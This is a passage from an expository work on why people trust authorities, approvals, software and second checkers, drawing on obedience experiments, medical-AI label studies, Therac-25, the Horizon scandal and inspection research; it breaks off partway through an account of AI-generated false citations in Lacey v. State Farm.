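Nearly all of Hofling's nurses obeyed a doctor's order given by telephone, although Milgram's volunteers obeyed much less often when the experimenter telephoned his orders. A likely reason for the difference is that Milgram's volunteers could hear a man screaming. Many of them wanted to stop, and they found it easier when the experimenter wasn't in the room. The nurses were on a quiet ward and the request was routine, so most of them probably felt no urge to resist, and the doctor's absence made little difference. If the accountant has no doubts about the figure, it will likewise matter little to her whether the specialist is in the office or on the telephone.

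### Following a guide that has failed

Except in the stock-buying game, people in these experiments had little or no experience of the authority's mistakes before they had to decide. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) let people watch a robot guide fail first. Twenty-six people then had to decide whether to follow it during what looked like a fire.

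Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers asked each of 26 volunteers to follow a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which performed badly for half of the volunteers, for example by going into the wrong room and circling twice. While the volunteer sat in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Outside the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 volunteers followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, which had exit signs.

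The researchers then tried other kinds of failure with 16 more people. For several, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For others, the robot pointed during the emergency towards a dark room blocked by furniture. According to R&D World, 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for instructions, and 3 left through the marked exit. The first 26 had all followed it, which implies that 11 of the last 16 did.

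Telling people that a robot has broken down gives them a reason to doubt it. But the researchers had also introduced the robot as a guide and asked people to follow it, which may have mattered more. Some volunteers may have guessed that the researchers still wanted them to follow it.

The Georgia Tech Research Institute doesn't mention where the researchers stood during the alarm, which matters because anyone who could see an experimenter standing calmly in the smoke would have had good reason to think there was no fire. Even without an experimenter in view, the volunteers knew they were in a university study about robots. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, a 2022 paper from the same line of research, acknowledges how hard it is to make a staged emergency realistic and lists many factors as unexplored.

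The result is also less alarming than "all 26" sounds because the back exit was a real exit, so the volunteers who took it hadn't acted on a wrong answer. Only those who headed for the blocked room clearly had. In addition, only 13 volunteers had watched the robot fail. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group that size would contain no refusers about one time in twenty.

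People in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that made mistakes, but most people in this experiment followed one. The researchers suggest that time pressure may have turned the robot into an "authority figure". Time pressure alone might also explain this, since people in a smoky corridor may follow anything that points to a way out.

### Compliance and checking

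Most of these studies recorded what people did with the advice or order, but not whether they checked it. Compliance is a poor measure of checking, because people can follow advice after checking it or reject it on a hunch.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | What this reveals about checking |
|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | What patients said about trust | Some wanted a doctor to check; they couldn't check a scan themselves |
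| Engelmann and colleagues | Choices and brain activity | Indirect signs that people did less valuing of their own |
| Suen and colleagues | Choices, brain activity and what people said about their strategies | One person admitted to making no independent judgements |
| Milgram | The highest shock each volunteer gave | Nothing in the totals, though some transcripts include requests for a check |
| Hofling | Whether nurses set out to give the drug, and whether they had noticed the dose | Roughly half of those who obeyed had missed the overdose |
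| Rank and Jacobson | Whether nurses obeyed | The nurses were free to consult colleagues, but the figure of 2 in 18 counts only obedience |
| Robinette and colleagues | Which way people went | Nothing |

Hofling's experiment comes closest to measuring checking, because it distinguished nurses who noticed the overdose from nurses who didn't. But noticing a dose on a label is a very small check, and the researchers found out who had noticed by asking the nurses afterwards. A nurse might rather say she hadn't noticed an overdose than admit she had seen it and gone ahead.

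These experiments provide good evidence that authority can make people comply, but weaker evidence that it stops them checking, because none of them tested that directly. A direct test would give people an output that contained an error and an easy way to find it. An expert would reassure half of them and say nothing to the others, and the researchers would record who checked.

### Why people give way

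Engelmann and colleagues' idea of offloading is the simplest explanation. People think less for themselves because someone better qualified seems to have done the thinking already. This needn't be foolish, and it resembles what defenders of pre-emption recommend. Offloading fits the people who kept following an expert they had never seen, and it may fit the nurses who missed the overdose. It doesn't fit Prozi at all, because he had thought about the learner's condition and reached an alarming conclusion, but still carried on.

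Milgram had a different explanation for people like Prozi. He argued that people who submit to an authority come to see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes, and so stop feeling responsible for what they do. He called this the agentic state. Prozi's behaviour seems to support this explanation, since he asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility and continued once the experimenter said yes.

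But the volunteers who secretly gave weak shocks over the telephone can't have seen themselves simply as the experimenter's instruments, because they were deceiving him to protect the learner. There is also no good evidence that Hofling's nurses were in an agentic state because, as Simply Psychology points out, nobody asked them who they thought was responsible. The nurses who assumed the dose was safe were judging the doctor's expertise, and they could have done so while feeling fully responsible for the patient.

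Milgram compared his volunteers with Adolf Eichmann, whom Hannah Arendt had portrayed as an uninspired bureaucrat. *Shock Treatment*, an article on restaging Milgram's experiments, cites historical research that casts doubt on this portrait. Eichmann and other Nazi officials seem to have known exactly what they were doing, believed in it and shown a good deal of initiative.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher therefore prefer an explanation they call engaged followership. On their account, people obey an authority when they identify with its cause and believe they are helping to achieve something worthwhile. Milgram's transcripts contain some support for this too. Morris Braverman, a social worker who laughed uncontrollably as he gave the last shocks, explained that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it". Bruno Batta,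 a welder, said he was honoured to have helped. Brandt refused when the experimenter told her that she had no other choice, an order that made no appeal to science.

Haslam, Reicher and a colleague also compared obedience in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment with ratings of how far each version would lead a volunteer to identify with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where the raters expected volunteers to identify with the experimenter. This is useful evidence, but the raters were psychologists and students reading about the experiments decades later, and they may have misjudged how the volunteers felt.

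Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, expected people to obey less if they had taught the learner before testing him, and their results partly confirmed this. Of the 40 participants who only tested the learner, 36 pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. Teaching the learner might make participants identify with him, as Haslam and Reicher would predict, but it might also make them like him or feel responsible for him. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

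Another explanation is that questioning an expert is embarrassing. Milgram noticed that a volunteer could not stop without implying that the experimenter was wrong about his own experiment, and that the volunteer feared seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude". Some volunteers were even reluctant to hurt the experimenter's feelings. When Prozi asked whether the learner might be dead, he apologised in case he was being rude.

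This seems the best explanation of why the telephone made such a difference, because it is much easier to disappoint someone who isn't watching. It also fits the nurses who could cite the dangers of Valium, since a person with a good reason to refuse has less cause to feel rude. It can't explain why people who were alone in a brain scanner followed an expert's advice, since ignoring him would have offended nobody. Nor does it explain the nurses who never noticed anything wrong.

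If the accountant had been too embarrassed to check the figure in front of the specialist, she might well open the invoices once he went out for lunch. If she had offloaded the judgement to him because his confidence persuaded her that there was nothing to find, she would leave them unopened. She might also leave them unopened because her firm had just bought the system and she badly wanted it to work, in which case Haslam and Reicher's account would fit her best.

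## Endorsements, approvals and official assurances

Suppose the specialist has gone home and the accountant is alone with the figure and the invoices. She notices on the login page that a professional body of accountants has approved the system. Nobody will take offence now if she checks the figure against the invoices, but the approval may lead her to skip the check.

An approval is often better evidence than a remark like the specialist's. The professional body probably has nothing to gain from sales, and it may have tested the system on thousands of invoices. But it hasn't seen this client's invoices either, so she has to work out how much she can infer from its approval about this figure.

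### From the institution to the single answer

Researchers call it trust transfer when someone trusts one thing because of its connection with another they already trust. The accountant would be doing this three times. She trusts the professional body, so she accepts its verdict on the system, which leads her to trust the version in her office and therefore to accept the figure.

Trust transfer seems to be common in medicine. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in medical AI. In one, Swedish women's trust in AI for mammography depended on their trust in the health system. In another, German patients with prostate cancer trusted AI more if a physician controlled it, much as the Norwegian patients in Berger's interviews did.

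In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 heart patients in the United States mock information labels for two AI products. According to the labels, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat, but had not authorised a system that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. Half the participants said that a product's regulatory status raised or lowered their trust in it. One man said that reading about the missing approval had "taken a lot of the wind out of my sails". Some participants seemed to stop considering the watch once they read that it had been cleared.

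Many of them didn't understand the name of that clearance, 510(k). To get it, a maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, and it usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial. Clearance is useful information, but it establishes less than most people would mean by "the FDA has approved it". Yoo and colleagues worry that patients may take an approval to mean that the device has no risks, or that it was trained on data from people like themselves. So someone can have good reasons to trust a regulator and still be wrong about what it found.

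The verdict may also not apply to the system someone actually uses. The professional body's tests, like Ruth's forty comparisons, are evidence only about versions and invoices similar to those tested. Ruth knew which version and invoices she had tested, but the accountant would have to look up what the professional body used.

Even a sound approval of a system can mislead people about a single output. Suppose a regulator has correctly established that a watch detects 95% of people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes, and gives no alert to 95% of people without it. If 20 of 1,000 wearers have the condition, the watch will alert 19 of them, along with 49 of the 980 who don't have it. Only 19 of the 68 alerts, or 28%, are right, while 931 of the 932 people who get no alert don't have the condition. The approval covers both results, but a wearer has much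 more reason to trust the absence of an alert than an alert.

An approval also rarely includes an error rate that the accountant could use in her checking rule. If the professional body approves any system that gets fewer than one figure in ten wrong, the chance of an error could be 9% or 1%. At 9%, the half-hour check saves £81 on average, well above its £30 cost. At 1%, it saves only £9, so she should skip it.

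### Approval and the wish for a second opinion

An approval might make people more willing to use a system without making them check it any less. The closest evidence comes from *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 340 US adults to imagine that their own clinician had recommended an AI smartwatch and phone app for detecting atrial fibrillation. They varied eight pieces of information on the product's label, including its accuracy, whether a regulator had approved it, whether medical experts endorsed it, and whether the patient's clinician verified its results.

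In the first of two experiments, participants saw 16 pairs of labels and chose the device they would trust more in each pair. Mentioning regulatory approval raised the probability of choosing a device by 19.3 percentage points. High rather than low accuracy raised it by 16.6 points, oversight by a clinician by 15.5, and information about what the AI added to usual care by 14.1. Expert endorsement raised it by only 7.3 points. Whether the maker would look for faults proactively or wait for them to come up had no detectable effect. When participants chose the device they would be more likely to use, clinician oversight had the largest effect, at 17.9 points, and approval fell to fourth, at 13.3.

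In the second experiment, each participant rated four labels one at a time. They rated their agreement with statements including "I would seek a second opinion" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Across all labels, 63% of the ratings of this statement were 4 or 5. The table gives odds ratios for four of the eight pieces of information, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

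| Information on the label | Would trust the results | Would have doubts | Would seek a second opinion | Would use the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | 1.26 (0.98–1.64) | 0.61 (0.48–0.78) | 0.63 (0.48–0.83) | 1.73 (1.31–2.30) |
| Clinician oversight | 1.21 (0.94–1.55) | 0.80 (0.63–1.03) | 0.75 (0.57–0.97) | 1.47 (1.12–1.94) |
| High rather than low accuracy | 1.48 (1.16–1.90) | 0.77 (0.61–0.98) | 0.80 (0.62–1.04) | 1.59 (1.22–2.07) |
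| Expert endorsement | 1.30 (1.01–1.68) | 0.89 (0.70–1.13) | 0.93 (0.71–1.21) | 1.17 (0.89–1.54) |

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.63 multiplies those odds by 0.63, which gives 0.945, or a chance of about 49%. So if 60% of people would want a second opinion about a device whose label didn't mention approval, about 49% would want one if the label did. Clinician oversight, with an odds ratio of 0.75, would lower the 60% to about 53%. These conversions are approximate because the model estimates the effect on a given person, not on the whole group. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and if the interval includes 1, the result is not statistically significant at the usual level.

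Zhu and colleagues' results don't establish that approval discourages people from seeking a second opinion more than accuracy does. Only the result for approval is significant, but the two effects were not tested against each other, and the interval for accuracy runs from 0.62 to 1.04, so accuracy may well have the same effect as approval. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the odds ratio for approval at 0.79 times the one for accuracy, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.15, which is compatible with no difference. The evidence for a difference between approval and expert endorsement is slightly stronger (0.68, from 0.46 to 0.99). Comparing results by their significance can also mislead in the table's first column, where endorsement significantly raised trust in the results and approval did not, although the two estimates are 1.30 and 1.26.

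Some of these results may also be due to chance. The experiment produced 80 odds ratios, one for each combination of eight pieces of information and ten questions, and about four would be significant by chance even if nothing on the labels had any effect. The result for approval is unlikely to be one of those, but the result for clinician oversight, whose interval ends at 0.97, could be. The researchers also adjusted the figures in the table for how credible each participant found the label. Since mentioning approval made labels more credible, this adjustment may have removed part of approval's effect. Participants also already imagined that their own clinician had recommended the device, so an endorsement from other experts may have had little further effect.

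Caring more about approval than about accuracy may be reasonable, because an accuracy figure on a label may be only the maker's claim, while an approval suggests that somebody else has looked at it. In the first experiment, approval raised trust by 25.1 points among people with high health literacy and by 13.6 points among those with low health literacy, so it didn't mainly sway people who couldn't follow the numbers. Accuracy also mattered more to the high-literacy group.

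Participants in both experiments made hypothetical decisions about care, and saying that one would seek a second opinion is easier than arranging one. They were also volunteers from a research registry, 78% had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly all had health insurance. The study is therefore decent evidence that approval lowers people's stated wish to check, but weaker evidence about what patients do.

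### What it means for a clinician to verify a result

If a patient learns that a clinician verifies her watch's results, whether she should skip the second opinion depends on what the clinician does. If a cardiologist personally reads the heart trace, the patient already has a second opinion, and another may not be worth the trouble.

Of the 68 people whose watches gave an alert, 19 have atrial fibrillation, so a person with an alert has about a 28% chance of having the condition. If a cardiologist confirms 18 of the 19 correct alerts and rejects 45 of the 49 false ones, 18 of her 22 confirmations are right, and a patient with a confirmed alert has about an 82% chance. If a clinician instead glances at the watch's result and confirms nearly every alert, right or wrong, the chance stays at about 28% and the confirmation adds almost no information. Drugs that prevent strokes in people with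 atrial fibrillation can cause serious bleeding, so a patient whose doctor wants to prescribe them has good reason to find out whether the doctor assessed the alert independently. Even at 82%, she might reasonably want another test.

The label in the experiment told people to talk to their doctor if they received an alert. A clinician consulted only after an alert never sees the one in twenty people with atrial fibrillation whom the watch misses. If one of those people has palpitations, knowing that a clinician verifies the results shouldn't reassure them.

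Zhu and colleagues recommend that hospitals emphasise clinicians' active role in reviewing and overriding the AI, but warn that trust in clinicians can inflate patients' expectations and lead to overreliance. The recommendation seems right only if hospitals also explain what the clinician looks at. Otherwise hospitals may talk patients out of second opinions they need.

### When AI lowers trust in the doctor

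Although mentioning a doctor can make people trust an AI system more, people can also trust a doctor less when they're told about an AI system. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people read short stories about medical care. In some, participants trusted doctors who used AI about as much as doctors who didn't, but in others, participants who learned about the AI thought the doctor less competent, empathetic or trustworthy.

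The researchers suspected that people's reactions depend on how the doctor uses the AI. In their first experiment, 489 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. For some participants, the AI only highlighted features in pictures of the retina, while for others it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed. On a scale from 1 to 7, the second group reported lower trust in the medical decisions (5.00 compared with 5.37) and rated the doctor as less trustworthy (4.93 compared with 5.40). But both groups were about equally willing to follow the advice, another case of attitudes differing more than intentions.

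A second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. Participants still rated the doctor lower for using a suggested diagnosis if she looked at it together with the pictures, but not if she had first examined the pictures and formed her own view. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor.

These participants seem to have understood that a doctor who forms her own view first is more likely to notice an error than one who starts from the AI's answer. But they knew the order in which the doctor had worked only because the researchers had told them, and a real patient's doctor may not mention it.

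### Therac-25

In June 1985 a woman at a cancer clinic in Marietta, Georgia, told her technician that the radiation machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible. The machine was a Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government company. Between then and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, government records and letters in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

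An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware locks that stopped the beam if the settings were dangerous. For the Therac-25, AECL left much of this work to software. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors, on the grounds that the company had tested the programs extensively. The analysis nevertheless put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number. One operator later testified that her training had led her to believe the machine had so many safety mechanisms that it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient.

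After the accident in Marietta, the clinic's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver a beam without spreading it out properly. Three days later AECL's engineers called back and told him it could not. In July a second patient received an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL couldn't reproduce the fault, guessed that a switch had caused it, and after changing the design announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked about a patient's strange burns, AECL replied in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused them, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then AECL knew about the accident in Hamilton, the patient in Marietta had sued it, and the Canadian regulator had asked it for extra hardware locks.

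AECL doesn't appear to have known about the software faults when it gave these assurances, but it knew of a series of injuries that should have made it look for a fault. Patients and hospital physicists also had contrary evidence, but each hospital knew only about its own case. A burn that the machine supposedly couldn't cause is much easier to explain away when it has happened once than when it has happened at three hospitals. By telling Yakima that there had been no similar cases, AECL withheld the evidence that would have been most useful to the hospital.

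In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The screen displayed the correction, but the beam stayed at the much higher strength needed for X-rays. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, but he had received roughly a hundred times the intended dose. AECL's engineers tested the machine, couldn't make it fail, and told the clinic that an overdose was impossible. They suggested that he might have had an electric shock. Another engineering firm found no electrical problem, and the clinic started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same thing happened to another patient, who died within three weeks.

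This time the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and investigated it himself. The operator remembered what she had typed, and the two of them repeated it until "Malfunction 54" came back. It appeared only if she made the correction within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The company's earlier tests, however careful, had therefore been almost worthless as evidence, because anyone typing as slowly as its engineers did would have seen a machine that worked.

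The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986. AECL then worked to correct the fault Hager had found, but in January 1987 a different software fault caused another fatal overdose in Yakima. The eventual repairs included hardware locks that stopped the beam whatever the software did.

### Horizon

Hager found the fault in a few days because he had the machine and an operator who remembered her keystrokes. The British sub-postmasters who doubted the Horizon accounting system waited years for a proper check because other people held the records they needed.

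Sub-postmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local post offices under contract. From about 1999, Fujitsu's Horizon software calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office generally held them responsible for the difference and often prosecuted. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That is an increase from about 8 a year to about 56.

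Someone who trusted Horizon could take this increase to mean that the system was catching thieves whom the old accounts had missed, while someone who didn't could take it as a sign that the system was wrong. The number of convictions couldn't show who was right, because the convictions depended on Horizon too.

Even when software is very reliable, most of the people convicted on its evidence could be innocent. As an invented example, suppose that in a given year one sub-postmaster in 1,000 steals a large sum, and faulty software creates a large false shortfall in two branches in 1,000. Out of 10,000 branches, 10 have a thief and 20 have a false shortfall. The software has created no large false shortfall in 99.8% of branches, and a witness could truthfully tell a court that it is highly reliable. But two thirds of the sub-postmasters with a large shortfall are innocent. A court therefore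 needed to know how often a large shortfall was real, rather than how reliable Horizon was in general.

The Post Office assured sub-postmasters, courts and the public that Horizon worked, relying on Fujitsu for technical evidence. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has since examined what both organisations knew. The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, dealt with the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, and left the question of blame for later. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew the system was "afflicted by bugs, errors and defects" and that Post Office officials should have known it was faulty. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that he found some senior people at the Post Office did know that the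 version in use until 2010 could make errors. Williams also found a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

Sub-postmasters who had taken no money had the best evidence against the official assurances, but only they could be sure of it. Many have said that when they rang the Post Office's helpline, staff told them nobody else was having such problems. As with the Therac-25, this kept people with the same evidence from finding each other. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts that the magazine published seven sub-postmasters' stories in 2009 and that some of them then formed a group.

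The Post Office later received warnings from people it had hired. In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised it that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution had known about bugs and failed to disclose them. In 2015 the Post Office sacked Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants that was investigating Horizon. According to Computer Weekly, it then spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon had caused the shortfalls.

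The decisive check on Horizon was a lawsuit brought by 555 sub-postmasters. Suing together gave them enough money and leverage to obtain Fujitsu's log of known errors, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause, and had caused, false shortfalls. The Post Office had already agreed to pay the sub-postmasters £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. In May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

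Police are still investigating who knew what. They have identified 53 people of interest and interviewed 13 of them under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but say this could take up to five years longer without more staff.

### The presumption that computers work

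English law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could accept a computer's output as evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule because it "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. One of the Commission's reasons was that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by someone typing in wrong data, but Horizon's bugs were often neither.

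Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Tyler Burge defends a similar default right to believe what people say. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

In practice, sub-postmasters found it hard to challenge Horizon's figures. A sub-postmaster could show that his cash didn't match the computer's total, but the prosecution would treat this as evidence of theft. To show that the total was wrong, he needed records controlled by Fujitsu, which had a strong interest in defending Horizon. To get them, he usually needed to have a reason already to think the total was wrong.

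In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. It proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. The exclusions address a serious practical concern that many routine cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working, even though few of those cases would depend on a software fault.

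In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti went further. On 10 March 2026 she proposed abolishing the presumption and letting courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Most routine cases would not have needed proof of reliability. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, about other countries. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany a system has to pass formal tests before anyone can rely on its output. He observed that criminal trials in those countries had not come to a halt.

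Arbuthnot had left a meeting with Levitt believing that she wanted to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, and the bill has since become law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included possible rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting some computer evidence. Better rules could help defendants, but Arbuthnot complained that this approach leaves the presumption in place. Another peer, Baroness Kidron, called it a "quick fix" and asked how anyone could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it.

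That question matters for older cases too. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the same debate, Lord Beamish described Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. It ran on separate computers from floppy disks, some of them corrupted, and he said the program itself was wrong. The government has agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but the Post Office opposed the appeal when the first of their convictions went to the Court of Appeal. The sub-postmistress in one of the cases had already died, and her elderly husband was still waiting for the outcome.

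## Assuming that someone else has checked

At the accountant's firm, a partner reviews every set of accounts before it goes to the client. Having two people who could catch a wrong figure ought to make it much less likely to get through. But each has a reason to leave checking the invoices to the other, because the accountant knows that the partner will look at the figure after her, and the partner knows that she has already looked at it.

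### What a second checker adds

Suppose that an accountant and a partner at her firm each miss 10% of errors when checking carefully. Of 1,000 errors, the accountant misses 100. If the partner then checks independently, he finds 90 of those, so 10 errors, or 1%, get past them both. If he signs whatever she has passed, all 100 get through. The firm then misses 10% of errors, as it would with one checker, although two people have signed the accounts.

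The share of errors that get through is the share the first person misses multiplied by the share of those that the second person also misses. The second share may be high even if both people work hard, because some errors are difficult for anyone to see. If two careful checkers each miss 10% of errors, and half of the errors each misses are impossible to find from the invoices, together they miss about 5.3%, not the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

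Two checkers can also do worse than one if each relaxes because of the other. For example, a careful checker working alone might miss 10% of errors, while two relaxed checkers who each miss 40%, independently of each other, would together miss 16%. The pair does worse whenever each misses more than about 32%.

This can go wrong even if neither of them is lazy. With £1,000 at stake, as before, the accountant's half-hour check costs £30. It saves £90 on average if the partner doesn't check, but only £9 if he does, because he would catch most of the same errors. If she is sure that he will check, she is right to skip her own check, and the same is true for him. The firm needs one of them to open the invoices, but if each counts on the other, neither will. Both checks are worth paying for only if a wrong figure would cost more than about £3,300.

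### Social loafing

Even without making any such calculation, people may put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In some experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others were doing it with them.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) says people loaf more if nobody can tell who contributed what, if the task seems unimportant, if their partner is doing well, or if everyone is doing the same work. Someone who reviews a good accountant's figures meets at least the last two conditions. But people in teams sometimes work harder, either to outdo a colleague or to make up for a weak one.

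### Circuit boards after a robot

Cymek and colleagues tested whether people loaf when their teammate is a robot. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student had uncovered and for how long.

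Some students worked alone. The others received boards that a robotic arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. The arm only appeared to take pictures, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. They marked every defect in the first 240 images but left five unmarked in the last 80.

On average, students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. But the researchers detected no difference in effort. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and spent similar amounts of time on it, about 19 seconds per image at first and 11 by the end. Both said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. The students with the robot seem to have moved the square over the defects without noticing them, a problem that a manager could not have detected by measuring how long they spent checking.

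The evidence for a difference in defects found is not very strong. The result is statistically significant at p = .029, but this appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about .06. The difference could also have a cause other than loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes how people doing visual searches often miss things they rarely find. Before the last block, the students working alone had to find 72 defects themselves, whereas the robot had marked all of them for the other students. Those other students might have missed the later defects even if they had never thought of the robot as a teammate. The cause hardly matters to an employer, since anyone who reviews a reliable machine's work will also rarely find a defect themselves.

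The second check was still useful. The robot alone missed 5 of 96 defects, while the robot and a student together missed an average of 1.7. If the students had searched as well as those working alone, the average would have been about 0.8.

### Whether the second person can see the first one's answer

Cymek's later experiments used only human teams. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise, while ignoring the similar letter F. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and about 40 believed they were working in pairs, with one partner searching after the other.

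In the first, blinded experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Cymek expected both inspectors to loaf, but neither did. People working alone found 3.6 of every nine targets, first inspectors 4.5 and second inspectors 4.1, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The pairs found 71% of the targets. By the calculation above, two independent people, each as good as the solo inspectors, would have found about 64%.

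In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner but were part of the experiment. The marks were correct for three blocks of 80 images. No marks appeared in the last block, which left nine targets for the second inspector to find.

| Inspector | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last block, out of 9 | False alarms in the whole experiment |
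|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First of two | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second of two | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors. But loafing usually means doing less than one would do alone, and second inspectors did not differ significantly from people working alone in time, area searched or targets found. They did raise fewer false alarms, perhaps because they had learned that anything their partner left unmarked was probably harmless. Cymek found no loafing by that definition in either experiment, and in both, pairs found clearly more targets than individuals.

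These null results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because with about 20 people in a group, the experiments could reliably detect only large differences. In the last block of the second experiment, a partner who had been marking targets regularly also suddenly marked nothing in 80 images, which was an unusually obvious warning. Second inspectors searched slightly more of each image in that block, and Cymek thinks the missing marks were probably the reason. People get no such warning when a colleague overlooks one invoice in an otherwise careful file.

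Earlier studies that Cymek reviews had found more loafing, though not consistently:

- In a simulated chemical plant, where participants had three tasks to do at once, second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's ratings checked much less than people working alone. Those who could not see the ratings didn't.
- People reviewing a document spent less time and missed more errors if a very reliable person had already reviewed it, but not if an unreliable person had.
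- Inspectors looking for cracks in copper parts did no worse when they knew that someone would inspect the parts after them. Telling second inspectors that their partner was highly experienced made no difference either, probably because they could tell that the partner was finding only 66% of the flaws.
- In one study of people monitoring an automated system at the same time, pairs together checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone.

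Loafing therefore seems most likely when someone can see the first checker's answer, has learned that it is usually right, and has other work to do. There is less evidence that people check carelessly because somebody else will look later. In Cymek's second experiment, inspectors who knew a colleague would see their marks took slightly longer than people working alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

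### Lacey v. State Farm

Outside the laboratory, people can also disagree about who is supposed to check first and who second. This happened in April 2025 among lawyers suing the insurer State Farm on behalf of Jackie Lacey. Three of them described what they did and what they assumed in sworn statements, included in court papers from the federal trial court for the Central District of California (C.D. Cal., 2025).

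The dispute was about whether State Farm could keep some of its internal documents secret. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, shared the writing of a ten-page brief for Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court had appointed to settle the question. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases did not exist, and several quotations were invented.

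| Lawyer | What he did | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Trent Copeland, partner at Ellis George | Used AI tools to research an outline and emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning them | The people drafting the brief would check the citations |
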